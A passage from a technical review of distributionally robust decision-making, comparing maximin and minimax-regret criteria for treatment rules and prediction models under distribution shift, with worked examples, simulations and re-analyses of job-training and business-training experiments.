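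This objection mostly does not apply to robust welfare, because its shift set is centred on the training population, so a rule that does better in the training data has a correspondingly higher guarantee. The objection applies more strongly to robust gains. With a training gain of 1 and a radius of 2, the criterion rejects a treatment that could lose 1 but could also gain 3.

Manski prefers minimax regret because a rule with a small worst-case regret is close to optimal in every population. Maximin can give up a lot of welfare in one population for a tiny gain in another. Suppose rule A yields 12 in a boom and 4.0 in a slump, while rule B yields 8 and 4.1. Maximin selects B because it yields 0.1 more in the slump. Minimax regret selects A because its largest regret is 0.1, compared with 4 for B.

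But regret depends on which other rules are available. In the earlier example with two populations, A yielded 12 and 4, B yielded 8 and 6, and A had the lower worst-case regret. If a rule C that yields 0 and 11 is also available, the worst-case regrets become 7 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C. The planner then switches from A to B, even though neither minimax regret nor maximin would select C. The maximin choice is B with or without C. Minimax regret also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of welfare. An agency that has to keep average income above some level needs to know its robust welfare, because regret can be small even when every available rule falls below that level.

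Much of this dispute does not matter to an agency that cannot use lotteries, because both criteria select the training optimum when outcomes have no limits. Where lotteries are possible, many people object that equals deserve equal treatment. Manski replies that a lottery treats people equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance, but concedes that it does not do so afterwards. A planner who holds that equals must end up with the same treatment therefore has a reason to reject fractional rules, whatever their regret.

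Lotteries have another benefit, regardless of the criterion. The original sample contains no information about how far outcomes have shifted, but a lottery in the target population is a new randomised experiment. Manski proposes adaptive diversification, in which planners treat a share of each cohort, observe the results and revise the share for the next. His argument assumes that each cohort responds to treatment as the previous one did, so it works only if outcomes shift slowly compared with the time it takes to observe them, which may be several years for earnings after a training course.

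## The same question for prediction models

A prediction model guesses a person's outcome from their characteristics, and empirical risk minimisation selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The average loss of a model g in a whole population is its risk:

R(g; P) = E_P[ℓ(g(X), Y)]

For prediction models, the aim is to minimise risk instead of maximising welfare. A model's worst-case risk is its highest risk across the shift set. If worst-case risk is the same increasing function of training risk for every model, the model with the lowest training risk also has the lowest worst-case risk, as with welfare. Whether such a function exists depends on the loss and on what can shift.

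### When only the outcome shifts

Take squared error first. Keep the characteristics fixed and let outcomes move by an order-2 transport distance of at most ε. If RMSE(g) is the model's root mean squared error in training, its worst-case risk is

(RMSE(g) + ε)²

Each person's error in the target population is their training error plus the change in their outcome. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so if the root mean square change in outcomes is at most ε, the RMSE in the target population is at most RMSE(g) + ε. An adversary reaches this limit by increasing every error by the same proportion. For example, if RMSE(g) is 2 and ε = 1, every error grows by half, so an outcome 4 above its prediction moves up by another 2.

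Two models with RMSEs of 2 and 3 have training risks of 4 and 9, and worst-case risks of 9 and 16. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them grows from 5 to 7. For two treatment rules, by contrast, the gap in robust welfare never exceeds the gap in training welfare. A fitted model's excess risk can grow by a factor of up to 1 + ε/RMSE*, where RMSE* is the error of the best model in the class. Unless the best model predicts perfectly, worst-case risk therefore converges at the same rate as training risk, but with a larger constant.

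The distance has to suit the loss. Under an order-1 distance, the adversary can move a share 1/k of the people by kε each, which adds about kε² to the average squared error. This increase grows without limit as k grows, so every model has infinite worst-case risk and the criterion cannot rank them.

For absolute error, order 1 is the right choice. Moving a person's outcome by one unit raises their absolute error by at most one unit, and by exactly one if the outcome moves away from the prediction. The worst-case risk is therefore the mean absolute error plus ε. For classification, suppose the adversary may change the labels of a share δ of the people. It changes labels the classifier got right, so the error rate rises by δ, up to a maximum of 100%.

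If outcomes are bounded above and below, a large enough radius can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and everyone in training has an outcome of 0.9. A model that always predicts 0.9 has no error, and one that always predicts 0.5 has an absolute error of 0.4. At a radius of ε = 0.6, the first model's error can rise to 0.6, but the second's can't exceed 0.5 because no possible outcome is further than that from its prediction.

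### Classification error and reweighted populations

A classifier's prediction is either right or wrong, so the earlier result for yes-or-no outcomes under joint divergence limits applies to classifiers too. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower training error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the shift set is so large that both have a worst-case error of 100%. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for all f-divergences in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

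Hu and colleagues called this result too pessimistic and did not take it as support for ordinary training. They had expected a method designed for shifts to produce a different classifier from one designed for the training population. They attributed the result to using the error rate as the loss and to an adversary that can reweight every data point separately, and so gives more weight to whatever the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem shows that this robust objective adds nothing to empirical risk minimisation, but the ordinary classifier may still perform poorly under the shifts that occur in practice, and another objective might do better.

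### Convex surrogate losses

Software usually minimises a convex surrogate for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the model's score multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1, so a negative margin means a mistake. Under a KL limit, robust training is the same as ordinary training with the loss ℓ replaced by exp(ℓ/λ), where λ is the variable from the KL dual and falls as the radius grows. When λ = 1, the logistic loss becomes 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant.

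The exponential loss is much steeper than the logistic loss where the model is badly wrong. At a margin of −5 its slope is about 149 times as large, while at a margin of 5 the two slopes are almost equal. A few mislabelled people can therefore dominate the fit. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, for models with a single score, any solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss.

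They compared ordinary and divergence-robust training of linear classifiers in twelve experiments. The robust method had the higher average test error in all twelve, though sometimes only slightly. By their theorem, a higher error rate implies a higher worst-case error rate, so the robust method also did worse on the measure it is meant to improve.

Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, robust training with the surrogate still produces the best classifier for the training population. The predicted probabilities can change, though. Suppose that 90% of people with certain characteristics have the label +1 and that an adversary may change 10% of the labels. Ordinary logistic regression predicts a probability of 90%, while the robust version predicts 80% because the worst population has 80% positive labels. Both classify these people as +1. In a restricted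 model, the same coefficients apply to everyone, so changing the predicted probabilities for one group can alter the classifications of another.

### Shifts in the mix of groups

To get a classifier that differs from the ordinary one for a good reason, Hu and colleagues propose limiting the adversary. The user divides the training data into groups, for instance by label or by the time and place of collection. The adversary can change the groups' shares of the population but nothing within a group. For a moderate limit δ on the Pearson divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the groups' shares, worst-case error is

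R(g; P) + √δ · (standard deviation of the error rate across groups)

with each group weighted by its size. Suppose that one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%.

| Classifier | Error in large group | Error in small group | Training error | Worst-case error, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 11.6% |

In the worst case, the small group grows from 10% to 31% of the population. Classifier B then does better than classifier A, even though A is optimal on the training data.

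The trade-off between ordinary and worst-case error varied across Hu and colleagues' data sets. When the proportions of the labels could shift, the structured method raised ordinary error on the Adult data set from 15.3% to 18.7% and lowered worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it raised ordinary error from 10.0% to 12.7% and lowered worst-case error only from 14.4% to 13.8%. The test used the same set of shifts as the training, which favours the structured method.

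*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) also lets only the label proportions vary, and applies the idea to neural networks. Mandal's *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies the group structure to treatment rules. With k known groups, the part of robust regret due to sampling is of order √(k log k / n), up to logarithmic factors.

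### Shifts in the characteristics

Transport robustness changes the chosen model when characteristics can move. A linear model with coefficients β predicts βᵀX, so moving a person's characteristics by a vector v changes the prediction by βᵀv. A model with large coefficients is more exposed to such movements. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, show that if only characteristics shift, within an order-2 radius of ε, the lowest achievable worst-case squared error is

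min over β of (RMSE(β) + ε‖β‖)²

The norm ‖β‖ depends on how one measures the size of a movement. If the size is the largest change in any single characteristic, ‖β‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The robust model is then the square-root lasso, a common method that sets many coefficients to zero. If the outcome can move too, the vector inside the norm gains an extra entry of 1. When only the outcome can move, only that entry remains, which gives the earlier formula.

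Two models with one characteristic each illustrate the difference at ε = 0.2.

| Model | Coefficient | Training RMSE | Worst-case RMSE, outcome shift | Worst-case RMSE, characteristic shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| B | 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Once characteristics can shift by more than 0.1, model B has the better guarantee.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy find the same kind of penalty for two surrogate losses. Under an order-1 distance, the worst-case logistic and hinge losses each equal the corresponding training loss plus ε‖β‖. The review by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives a general version. Under an order-1 distance, worst-case risk is at most the training risk plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to whatever can shift. Worst-case risk equals this bound if the loss is convex in the shifting quantities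 and those quantities can take any value. The steepest slope of absolute error with respect to the outcome is 1 for every model, so the penalty is the same for all of them. The slope with respect to characteristics grows with the coefficients.

People who already penalise large coefficients therefore have some protection against shifts in characteristics, but the usual penalty may be too small. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy choose the radius to allow for sampling error, and for a fixed number of characteristics the resulting penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even though a difference between two populations does not shrink as the sample grows.

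### Regret in prediction

Risk includes noise that no model can predict, so the model with the lowest worst-case risk can have large regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two possible target populations. In one, the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is squared error, and only two predictions are available.

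| Prediction | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, coin flip | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising worst-case risk selects 0.6 because 0.6 does slightly better on the coin flip, where 0.25 of the risk is unavoidable. This choice adds 0.21 to the risk in the population where a good prediction was possible.

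Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours minimising worst-case risk over minimising worst-case regret. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third has risks of 0 and 1, so regret in the first population is measured against its risk of 0. Minimax regret selects the first model because its regret in the first population is slightly lower than the second model's, even though the second model's risk is 0.5 lower in the second population.

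Worst-case regret is also easier to learn from a sample than worst-case risk. For squared error and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang's method approaches the lowest possible worst-case regret at a rate of 1/n, up to a constant factor. In an example they construct, worst-case risk converges no faster than about 1/√n, because the noise that cancels out of regret remains in the risk. Mandal obtains faster rates for worst-case gains from treatment rules when KL or Pearson divergence limits the shift in characteristics, but assumes that few people in the worst-case population have treatment effects near zero.

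Agarwal and Zhang's two populations are hand-picked. If the shift set is instead centred on the training population, ordinary training can also minimise worst-case regret. One example is linear regression with an intercept, where only outcomes shift, outcomes are unbounded, and shifts are measured by the order-2 distance. A model's regret in a target population is then the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best linear model there. For every shift, the set also contains one that moves each outcome equally far in the opposite direction, and so moves the best linear model the opposite way. A model that differs from the training optimum may be closer to one of the two new optima, but it cannot have lower regret than the training optimum in both. The training optimum therefore has the lowest worst-case regret, which is ε² and occurs when everyone's outcome rises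 by ε.

A fitted model with a sampling regret of r has a regret of at most (√r + ε)² in any target population. If r = 0.04 and ε = 1, that is 1.44. This bound supports empirical risk minimisation more strongly than the formula for worst-case risk does, because it limits how much better any other linear model could have done. Risk and regret also have different worst cases. The training optimum's risk is highest in the population where all its errors grow by the same factor, but its regret there is zero because no other linear model does better.

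For absolute error, regret in a target population is at most r + 2ε, compared with r + ε for treatment rules. The extra ε arises because the same shift can move an outcome away from one model's prediction and towards another's. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) takes a similar two-step approach for a finite set of decisions. It bounds the sampling error of the decision with the lowest average loss, then extends the guarantee to moderate shifts.

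Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, study losses that are jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantities and strictly convex in the decision. They prove that if the decision and the uncertain quantities are both unconstrained, the decision that minimises training risk also has the lowest worst-case regret under transport shifts of every radius, for any transport distance of order 2 or higher. The theorem does not cover linear regression with shifting characteristics, because its loss contains squared products of coefficients and characteristics.

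For other smooth losses, they show that if the training optimum is unique, its distance from the regret-minimising decision shrinks faster than ε as ε approaches zero. Its distance from the decision that minimises worst-case risk typically shrinks in proportion to ε. If several models fit the data equally well, the regret criterion selects among them. For example, in least squares with two identical characteristics, the data do not determine how to divide the effect between the two. If the size of the coefficients is limited and the characteristics shift, the criterion selects the solution with the smallest coefficients.

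Agreement with ordinary training can fail when the loss has a kink. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand in training is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and can shift by an order-2 distance of 10.

| Criterion | Copies ordered | Lowest expected profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training profit | 116.6 | 167.4 | 6.0 |
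| Worst-case profit | 111.5 | 167.6 | 8.8 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.5 | 166.6 | 3.1 |

A missed sale costs 1.9 and an unsold copy only 0.1, so minimising worst-case regret means ordering more. The order from ordinary training has twice the regret of the best order but still beats the order chosen for worst-case profit, which gains only 0.2 in the worst case. When copies are expensive, for example, minimising worst-case regret can instead mean ordering fewer.

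The policy that is optimal for the training distribution may also fail to minimise regret when decisions are repeated. Fiechtner and Blanchet point to *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (2026), which studies the control of a system with quadratic costs over several periods. The policy may fail there if the disturbances in every period come from the same unknown distribution, because the controller can learn about that distribution over time.

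### Noisy labels

An outcome shift can also occur without an adversary, for example when annotators mislabel some of the training data. The training population then has noisy labels and the target population has correct ones, while the characteristics are the same in both. The direction of this shift does not depend on which classifier the analyst chooses.

Suppose there are K classes, and each label is wrong with probability ρ and equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. Then

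noisy error = ρ + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · true error

As long as the share of wrong labels, ρ, is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, a classifier with a lower error on the noisy labels also has a lower true error. This holds for any class of models, and with ten classes it holds even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong. But noise increases the amount of data needed to tell classifiers apart. With two classes and 40% wrong labels, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% have error rates of 41% and 42% on the noisy labels. The gap is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as much data.

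Real annotators confuse some cases more than others. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal at each value of the characteristics. For two classes, let η(x) be the true probability of the first class and η̃(x) the probability that the label names it. The relative signal strength is

(η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½)

or zero if this is negative. If the true probability is 0.9 and the noisy one 0.7, the strength is 0.5. A wrong classification at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the true error rate and |2η̃(x) − 1| to the noisy one, compared with the best choice. If the strength is above κ, the true loss is therefore less than 1/κ times the noisy loss.

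Let s be the share of people for whom the strength is κ or less. Zhu and colleagues show that if the class of classifiers contains the best one for the noisy labels, minimising the noisy error rate gives an expected regret on correct labels of at most s plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithmic factors, where V is a multiclass version of the VC dimension. They also prove that for every method there is a population in which expected regret is at least (1 − 1/K)s plus a term of order 1/(κ√n). No method can tell from the sample alone when labels point to the wrong class.

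This supports empirical risk minimisation, since no method that uses only the noisy data can do much better in the worst case. An analyst who also knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes can correct the loss for those errors.

The theorem concerns exact minimisation of the error rate in a class of limited complexity. Large neural networks trained on noisy labels often fit the noise, and Zhu and colleagues found that one such network became less accurate as they added more label noise. They instead fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct, using image features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels. On CIFAR-100N, a set of images with human labelling errors, this reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier method. Much of that lead may come from the features. On the noisiest version of the ten-class set, where about 40%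 of the labels are wrong, the method reached 95.7%, slightly below the 96.3% of the best specialised method. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, in this version, a wrong class is the most likely noisy label for at most about 4% of images.

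## Simulations and re-analysed trials

The theorems describe the best rules for a given shift set. How well a rule fitted to a finite sample performs after a shift is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in two ways. Some simulate a population, introduce a shift and compare methods, which tests each method only against the shift they chose. Others use data from a real trial to compute how low welfare could fall under shifts within a given radius. This measures how sensitive a rule is to shifts, but the researchers do not observe how the rule performs in a second population.

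### Planted shifts in outcomes

In 2020, Blanchet and colleagues reported that their rule for joint KL shifts was robust in synthetic data, unlike standard methods, and then applied it to the Michigan voting data. Wang and colleagues reused one of the synthetic designs to test their own method, which guards only against shifts in outcomes given characteristics.

Each simulated person has five characteristics and can receive one of three treatments. The average outcome under each treatment is a linear function of the first two characteristics, with slopes that make each treatment best for about a third of the people. Outcomes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the treatment. In the training data, people have a 50% chance of receiving the treatment that is best for them and a 25% chance of receiving each of the others. The methods have to estimate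 these probabilities.

Wang and colleagues trained rules on samples of 7,500 to 19,500 people, with 50 random seeds, and evaluated them on 100 test sets of 10,000 people each. Their only benchmark was the joint-shift method of Blanchet and colleagues with the same radius. They did not test a rule that ignores shifts, but the design is simple enough to calculate how one would perform. If the characteristics are spread evenly over the unit ball, the depth-2 decision tree that maximises training welfare yields 0.396, and the average standard deviation under it is 0.504. By the formula for normal outcomes, its robust welfare is 0.396 − 0.504√(2δ).

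| KL radius δ, at each value of the characteristics | Outcome-shift method, 19,500 people | Joint-shift method, 19,500 people | Best tree for training welfare, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 | 0.237 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 | 0.171 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.077 |

The outcome-shift method does much better than its benchmark at every radius, but only about as well as the tree that ignores shifts. The figures in the last column assume unlimited data, and a tree fitted to 19,500 people would do slightly worse, so the robust method may have a small advantage in practice. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that ordinary welfare maximisation would have been a serious mistake here, even though KL sets are among those that can reorder rules.

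Conservatism cannot fully explain the benchmark's low score at δ = 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute its low scores to conservatism because it guards against shifts in characteristics that do not occur. However, a rule's guarantee against outcome shifts alone is never lower than its guarantee against joint shifts of the same size. The tree in the last column has a joint guarantee of about 0.2, so the rule with the best joint guarantee must have at least that much robust welfare on the table's measure, provided its class contains a rule as good as that tree. The benchmark scored 0.066, so most of the shortfall must come from something else, such as estimation error, a different class of rules or a local optimum.

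The figures in the table are worst cases computed from a formula. In a second test, Wang and colleagues drew new outcome distributions for each of the 100 test sets, choosing at random from those at a KL divergence of 0.1 from the originals. They recorded the lowest average outcome among the test sets.

| People in training data | Outcome-shift method | Joint-shift method |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 0.208 ± 0.015 | 0.188 ± 0.007 |
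| 19,500 | 0.217 ± 0.003 | 0.202 ± 0.004 |

The outcome-shift method was still ahead, but only by about 7% with the larger sample, and with the smaller sample the 95% intervals overlapped. The joint-shift method's lowest result with the larger sample was more than three times its robust welfare of 0.062. Random shifts of a given size therefore reduced welfare much less than the worst shift of that size, and the differences between rules in robust welfare were much larger than the differences after these random shifts.

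For their French application, Wang and colleagues used data from a large experiment in which unemployed people received intensive counselling from either a public agency or private firms. The outcome-shift method again had higher robust welfare than the joint-shift method. Wang and colleagues ran this stress test on the experiment's own data and did not try the rules on job seekers in another year or region.

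### A welfare-to-work programme with a reversed effect

Mandal simulated a much more severe shift. The design imitates GAIN, a Californian programme that offered job-training services to welfare recipients and whose effects differed considerably between counties. The original records are not freely available, so Mandal generated synthetic people with realistic ages, schooling and earnings. The training data contain 400 people from each of Riverside, San Diego and Tulare, and the test data contain 1,500 from each of Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles. The outcome is whether a person finds a job, and the chance of treatment depends slightly on schooling.

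In the training counties, people with more schooling benefit more from treatment. Mandal reversed this in the test counties, so that people with more schooling benefit less. For someone of average age with 14 years of schooling, treatment raises the chance of a job by 36 percentage points in Riverside and lowers it by about 15 points in Alameda.

A rule that treats everyone with at least 11 years of schooling shows how much harm this can do. The figures below are calculated from Mandal's coefficients, without applying the limits on schooling and on the probabilities.

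| Rule | Change in employment, Riverside | Change in employment, Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| Treat those with 11 or more years of schooling | +16 points | −4 points |
| Treat everyone | +12 points | +3 points |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

The schooling rule is close to the best threshold for Riverside, but in Alameda it is worse than treating no one.

Mandal compared ordinary empirical risk minimisation with three robust methods, all using depth-2 trees, and averaged the results over 12 seeds. Two of the robust methods limited the KL or Pearson divergence to 0.4. The third protected the worst-off 30%, which amounts to a limit on the density ratio. Mandal used all four methods to seek a high "advantage", which is the welfare of a rule minus the welfare of the opposite rule, which treats exactly the people the first rule leaves out.

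The tail-average method did significantly better than ordinary training in the test counties, and Mandal singles out Alameda and Butte. The theory behind the method does not explain this. Mandal's shift sets let the distribution of characteristics change but hold the treatment effect fixed at each value of the characteristics, whereas the planted shift changed mainly the treatment effects. The reversal in the effect of schooling could not have been predicted from the training data, so any protection was a by-product, for instance because the method happened to choose trees that relied less on schooling.

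The tail-average and KL methods beat ordinary training in the training counties as well as the test counties. If the measure is average advantage, no method could beat exact maximisation with enough data in the population used for fitting. The ordinary trees must therefore have done worse because of imperfect optimisation or sampling error, as the training data included only 1,200 people. The robust methods fit ten trees in turn and keep the one that scores best on the robust criterion. They also use robust estimates of outcomes and treatment probabilities. Some of their lead in the test counties may come from these differences in fitting rather than from robustness to the shift.

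An agency would learn little from the transport theorem in this design. If people with Riverside's characteristics responded to treatment as people in Alameda do, their treatment effects would change by about 35 percentage points on average, although the average effect would change by only about 10 points because many of the changes cancel out. The transport distance would then be at least 0.35. About 60% of people in Riverside find work under the schooling rule, so at a radius of 0.35 the theorem guarantees an employment rate of only 25%. The theorem still holds, and the training optimum still has the best guarantee in its class, but the shift is many times larger than the rule's 4-point lead over treating everyone in Riverside.

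Mandal concludes that the methods still need validation on real data from several sites. A different simulation could easily favour ordinary training. For example, if effects only halved in the test counties, the best rule in training would remain best wherever the mix of people was the same.

### Business training in Kenya

Adjaho and Christensen re-analysed McKenzie and Puerto's experiment on business training for women in rural Kenya. The course, developed by the International Labour Organization, covers subjects such as book-keeping, pricing and how to divide time between the household and the business. Of the 2,009 firms in the sample, 1,096 were assigned to training. One year later, training had raised average profits by 157 shillings, about 11% of their level before the experiment.

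The rule class is the set of depth-2 trees that split on a firm's profits before the training. Empirical welfare maximisation selects the rule "train firms with profits between 40 and 3,034 shillings", which includes 98% of the firms. Only about 40 firms fall outside this range, too few to tell with any confidence whether training would harm them.

If only outcomes can shift, each shilling of radius lowers the rule's robust welfare by one shilling, and the robust gain stays positive up to a radius of at least 157 shillings. Adjaho and Christensen also let earlier profits shift in their stress test, counting each shilling of movement as one shilling of distance. At a radius of 25 shillings, robust welfare is then more than 100 shillings below welfare in the training population, even under the assumptions most favourable to the rule.

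The extra loss comes from firms near the rule's cutoffs. Suppose a firm had earlier profits of 3,000 shillings and would gain 700 from training. If an adversary raises its earlier profits by 35 shillings, the firm passes the limit of 3,034 and loses the training and its 700-shilling gain. Each shilling of change therefore lowers welfare by 20 shillings, whereas lowering the firm's later profits by one shilling would lower welfare by only one. The Kenyan losses do not contradict the theorem, because it holds characteristics such as earlier profits fixed.

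The number of such firms depends on how much the effect of training varies between firms, which the experiment cannot measure. Adjaho and Christensen therefore compute robust welfare under two extreme couplings of the potential outcomes. In the most favourable case, the firms that would do best without training would also do best with it, and individual effects have a standard deviation of about 706 shillings. In the least favourable case, the order is reversed, and the standard deviation is about 3,225 shillings.

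| Rule | What can shift | Radius at which the robust gain reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rule | Outcomes only | At least 157 |
| Estimated rule | Outcomes and earlier profits, most favourable coupling | About 70 |
| Estimated rule | Outcomes and earlier profits, least favourable coupling | About 3 |
| Train everyone | Either | 157 |

The least favourable coupling is hard to believe, because it implies that the most successful firms without training would be the least successful with it. The true coupling is probably closer to the favourable end, but the data do not show how close. So at a radius between 3 and 70 shillings, the experiment alone cannot show whether the estimated rule is sure to beat training no one.

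Training every firm avoids the problem because it leaves no boundary for the adversary to push firms across, so the rule's guaranteed welfare falls by only one shilling for each shilling of radius. Adjaho and Christensen find the estimated rule attractive for small shifts, since under the favourable coupling it has higher robust welfare than other tree rules and than training no one. For larger shifts they recommend training all the firms, which adds only 2% to the number trained.

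Blanchet and colleagues choose a radius by treating the welfare an agency gives up when it switches to a robust rule as an insurance premium. They suggest plotting the best achievable robust welfare against the radius, then choosing the largest radius at which it has fallen by no more than the agency is willing to give up. If no shift occurs, the agency loses less than this amount, because the robust rule does better in the training population than in its own worst case. For outcome shifts measured by the transport distance, the agency gives up nothing, because the best rule does not change. In Kenya, protecting against shifts in earlier profits means training some 40 firms that the estimated rule leaves out. The agency gives up whatever the estimated rule gains by leaving them out, and also pays to train them.

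Adjaho and Christensen did not observe firms in another region or a later cohort of trainees, so they cannot say whether earlier profits are likely to shift in the most damaging way, leaving firms that benefit greatly from training just outside the limits. A general rise in prices would push some firms over the upper limit, but not specifically those that gain most.

### American job training

In the first version of their paper (2022), Adjaho and Christensen applied the same kind of stress test to the job-training experiment that Kitagawa and Tetenov had used. Among the 9,223 applicants in the sample, access to training raised earnings over 30 months by an average of $1,057. The estimated rule offers training to people with at most 15 years of education and at most $19,670 in earnings before the programme.

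They compared this rule with ten randomly chosen threshold rules, at radii from $0 to $2,000. They let both outcomes and characteristics shift, and converted years of education into dollars using the relation between education and earlier earnings. At the largest radius, the average effect could range from about −$943 to $3,057.

In a first analysis, they assumed that the effect of training varies between people only as a linear function of education and earlier earnings. Under this assumption, the estimated rule did best of the eleven. Another rule treats people with at least 8 years of education and earlier earnings of up to $21,160, which leaves out only a few applicants. Its robust welfare was $155 lower than the estimated rule's once the radius exceeded $150.

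Another of the random rules treats only applicants who earned up to $5,000 and had at most 12 years of education. Its robust welfare fell much faster because many applicants had exactly 12 years of education and earnings of about $5,000, so a small change in their characteristics was enough to exclude them from training.

The second analysis used the coupling that preserves people's rank, so among applicants with the same characteristics, those who would earn more without training would also earn more with it. The estimated rule remained close to the best, but the rule that leaves out only a few applicants was slightly better for radii of $400 or more.

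Adjaho and Christensen conclude that the estimated rule is "fairly robust", at least relative to other rules in the class. But they compare it with ten randomly chosen rules, many of which exclude large groups who would benefit, so the test is not demanding. The estimated rule also had an advantage because it was chosen for its high welfare in the same data. Treating everyone would be a harder comparison, since the best pair of thresholds in Kitagawa and Tetenov's estimates beats it by only $120 per applicant before costs. As in Kenya, treating everyone loses exactly one dollar of robust welfare per dollar of radius, so it does better than the threshold rule once shifts across the boundary reduce that rule's welfare by more than $120 beyond the radius.

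## How outcomes shift between real places and dates

The maximin theorem covers every outcome shift within the radius, including contrived ones. To find out which shifts occur in practice, researchers need data on characteristics and outcomes from both populations. Most have studied prediction models because outcome records exist for many places and years, whereas comparing treatment rules requires an experiment in each population.

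### Splitting a fall in accuracy

A model may do worse in a new place because of a characteristic shift, an outcome shift or both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to separate the two. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss among people with characteristics x in the training population, and R_Q(x) the same for the target population. These are comparable only for kinds of people who occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S of characteristics, with density proportional to

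p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of the characteristics in the two populations. The change in risk is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)], which is large if the people common to both populations are harder to predict than the training population as a whole.
- E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)], which holds characteristics fixed and so measures the effect of the outcome shift.
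- E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)], which is large if the model does badly on people who are common in the target population but rare in the training data.

They estimate these terms by training a classifier to predict which population a person comes from, then using its probabilities to reweight both samples towards S.

In one test, researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. The method attributed much of the fall to an outcome shift. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% and turned most of the outcome shift into a characteristic shift, so whether a change counts as an outcome shift depends on which variables the analyst has recorded.

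*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to American census data and to records of taxi rides and road accidents. It examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The outcome shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives 80%.

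| What the model predicts | Training and target population | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to outcome shift | R² between training and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
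| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly young, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the training population predicts its accuracy in the target population, across 22 methods with 200 settings each. The relationship was strong in the two pairs where characteristics shifted most and weaker in the five where outcomes shifted most. This is consistent with the results on worst-case risk, which concern the worst population in a set rather than any particular one. But an analyst who picks the most accurate model in California has little assurance that it will be among the best in Oregon.

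Only one of the seven pairs compares two dates, and its outcome shift was minor. That pair covers one state over seven years, so it is weak evidence that outcomes shift slowly in general.

A larger study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, analysed 7,650 pairs from three of the census tasks and also found that outcome shifts were more common than characteristic shifts. In image data, characteristic shifts are more common. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of data differ because people label an image by looking at it, so the image contains almost everything that determines the label, while a census form omits much of what determines a person's income.

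The 169 pairs are those with large falls in accuracy, so the 87% does not describe a typical pair. A fall in accuracy also doesn't mean that another model would have done better. Suppose 90% of people with certain characteristics have a positive outcome in training and 60% in the target population. A model that predicts a positive outcome for them loses 30 points of accuracy but still makes the best prediction. If the share instead falls from 60% to 40%, accuracy drops by only 20 points, but the opposite prediction becomes better.

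### The same experiment at many sites

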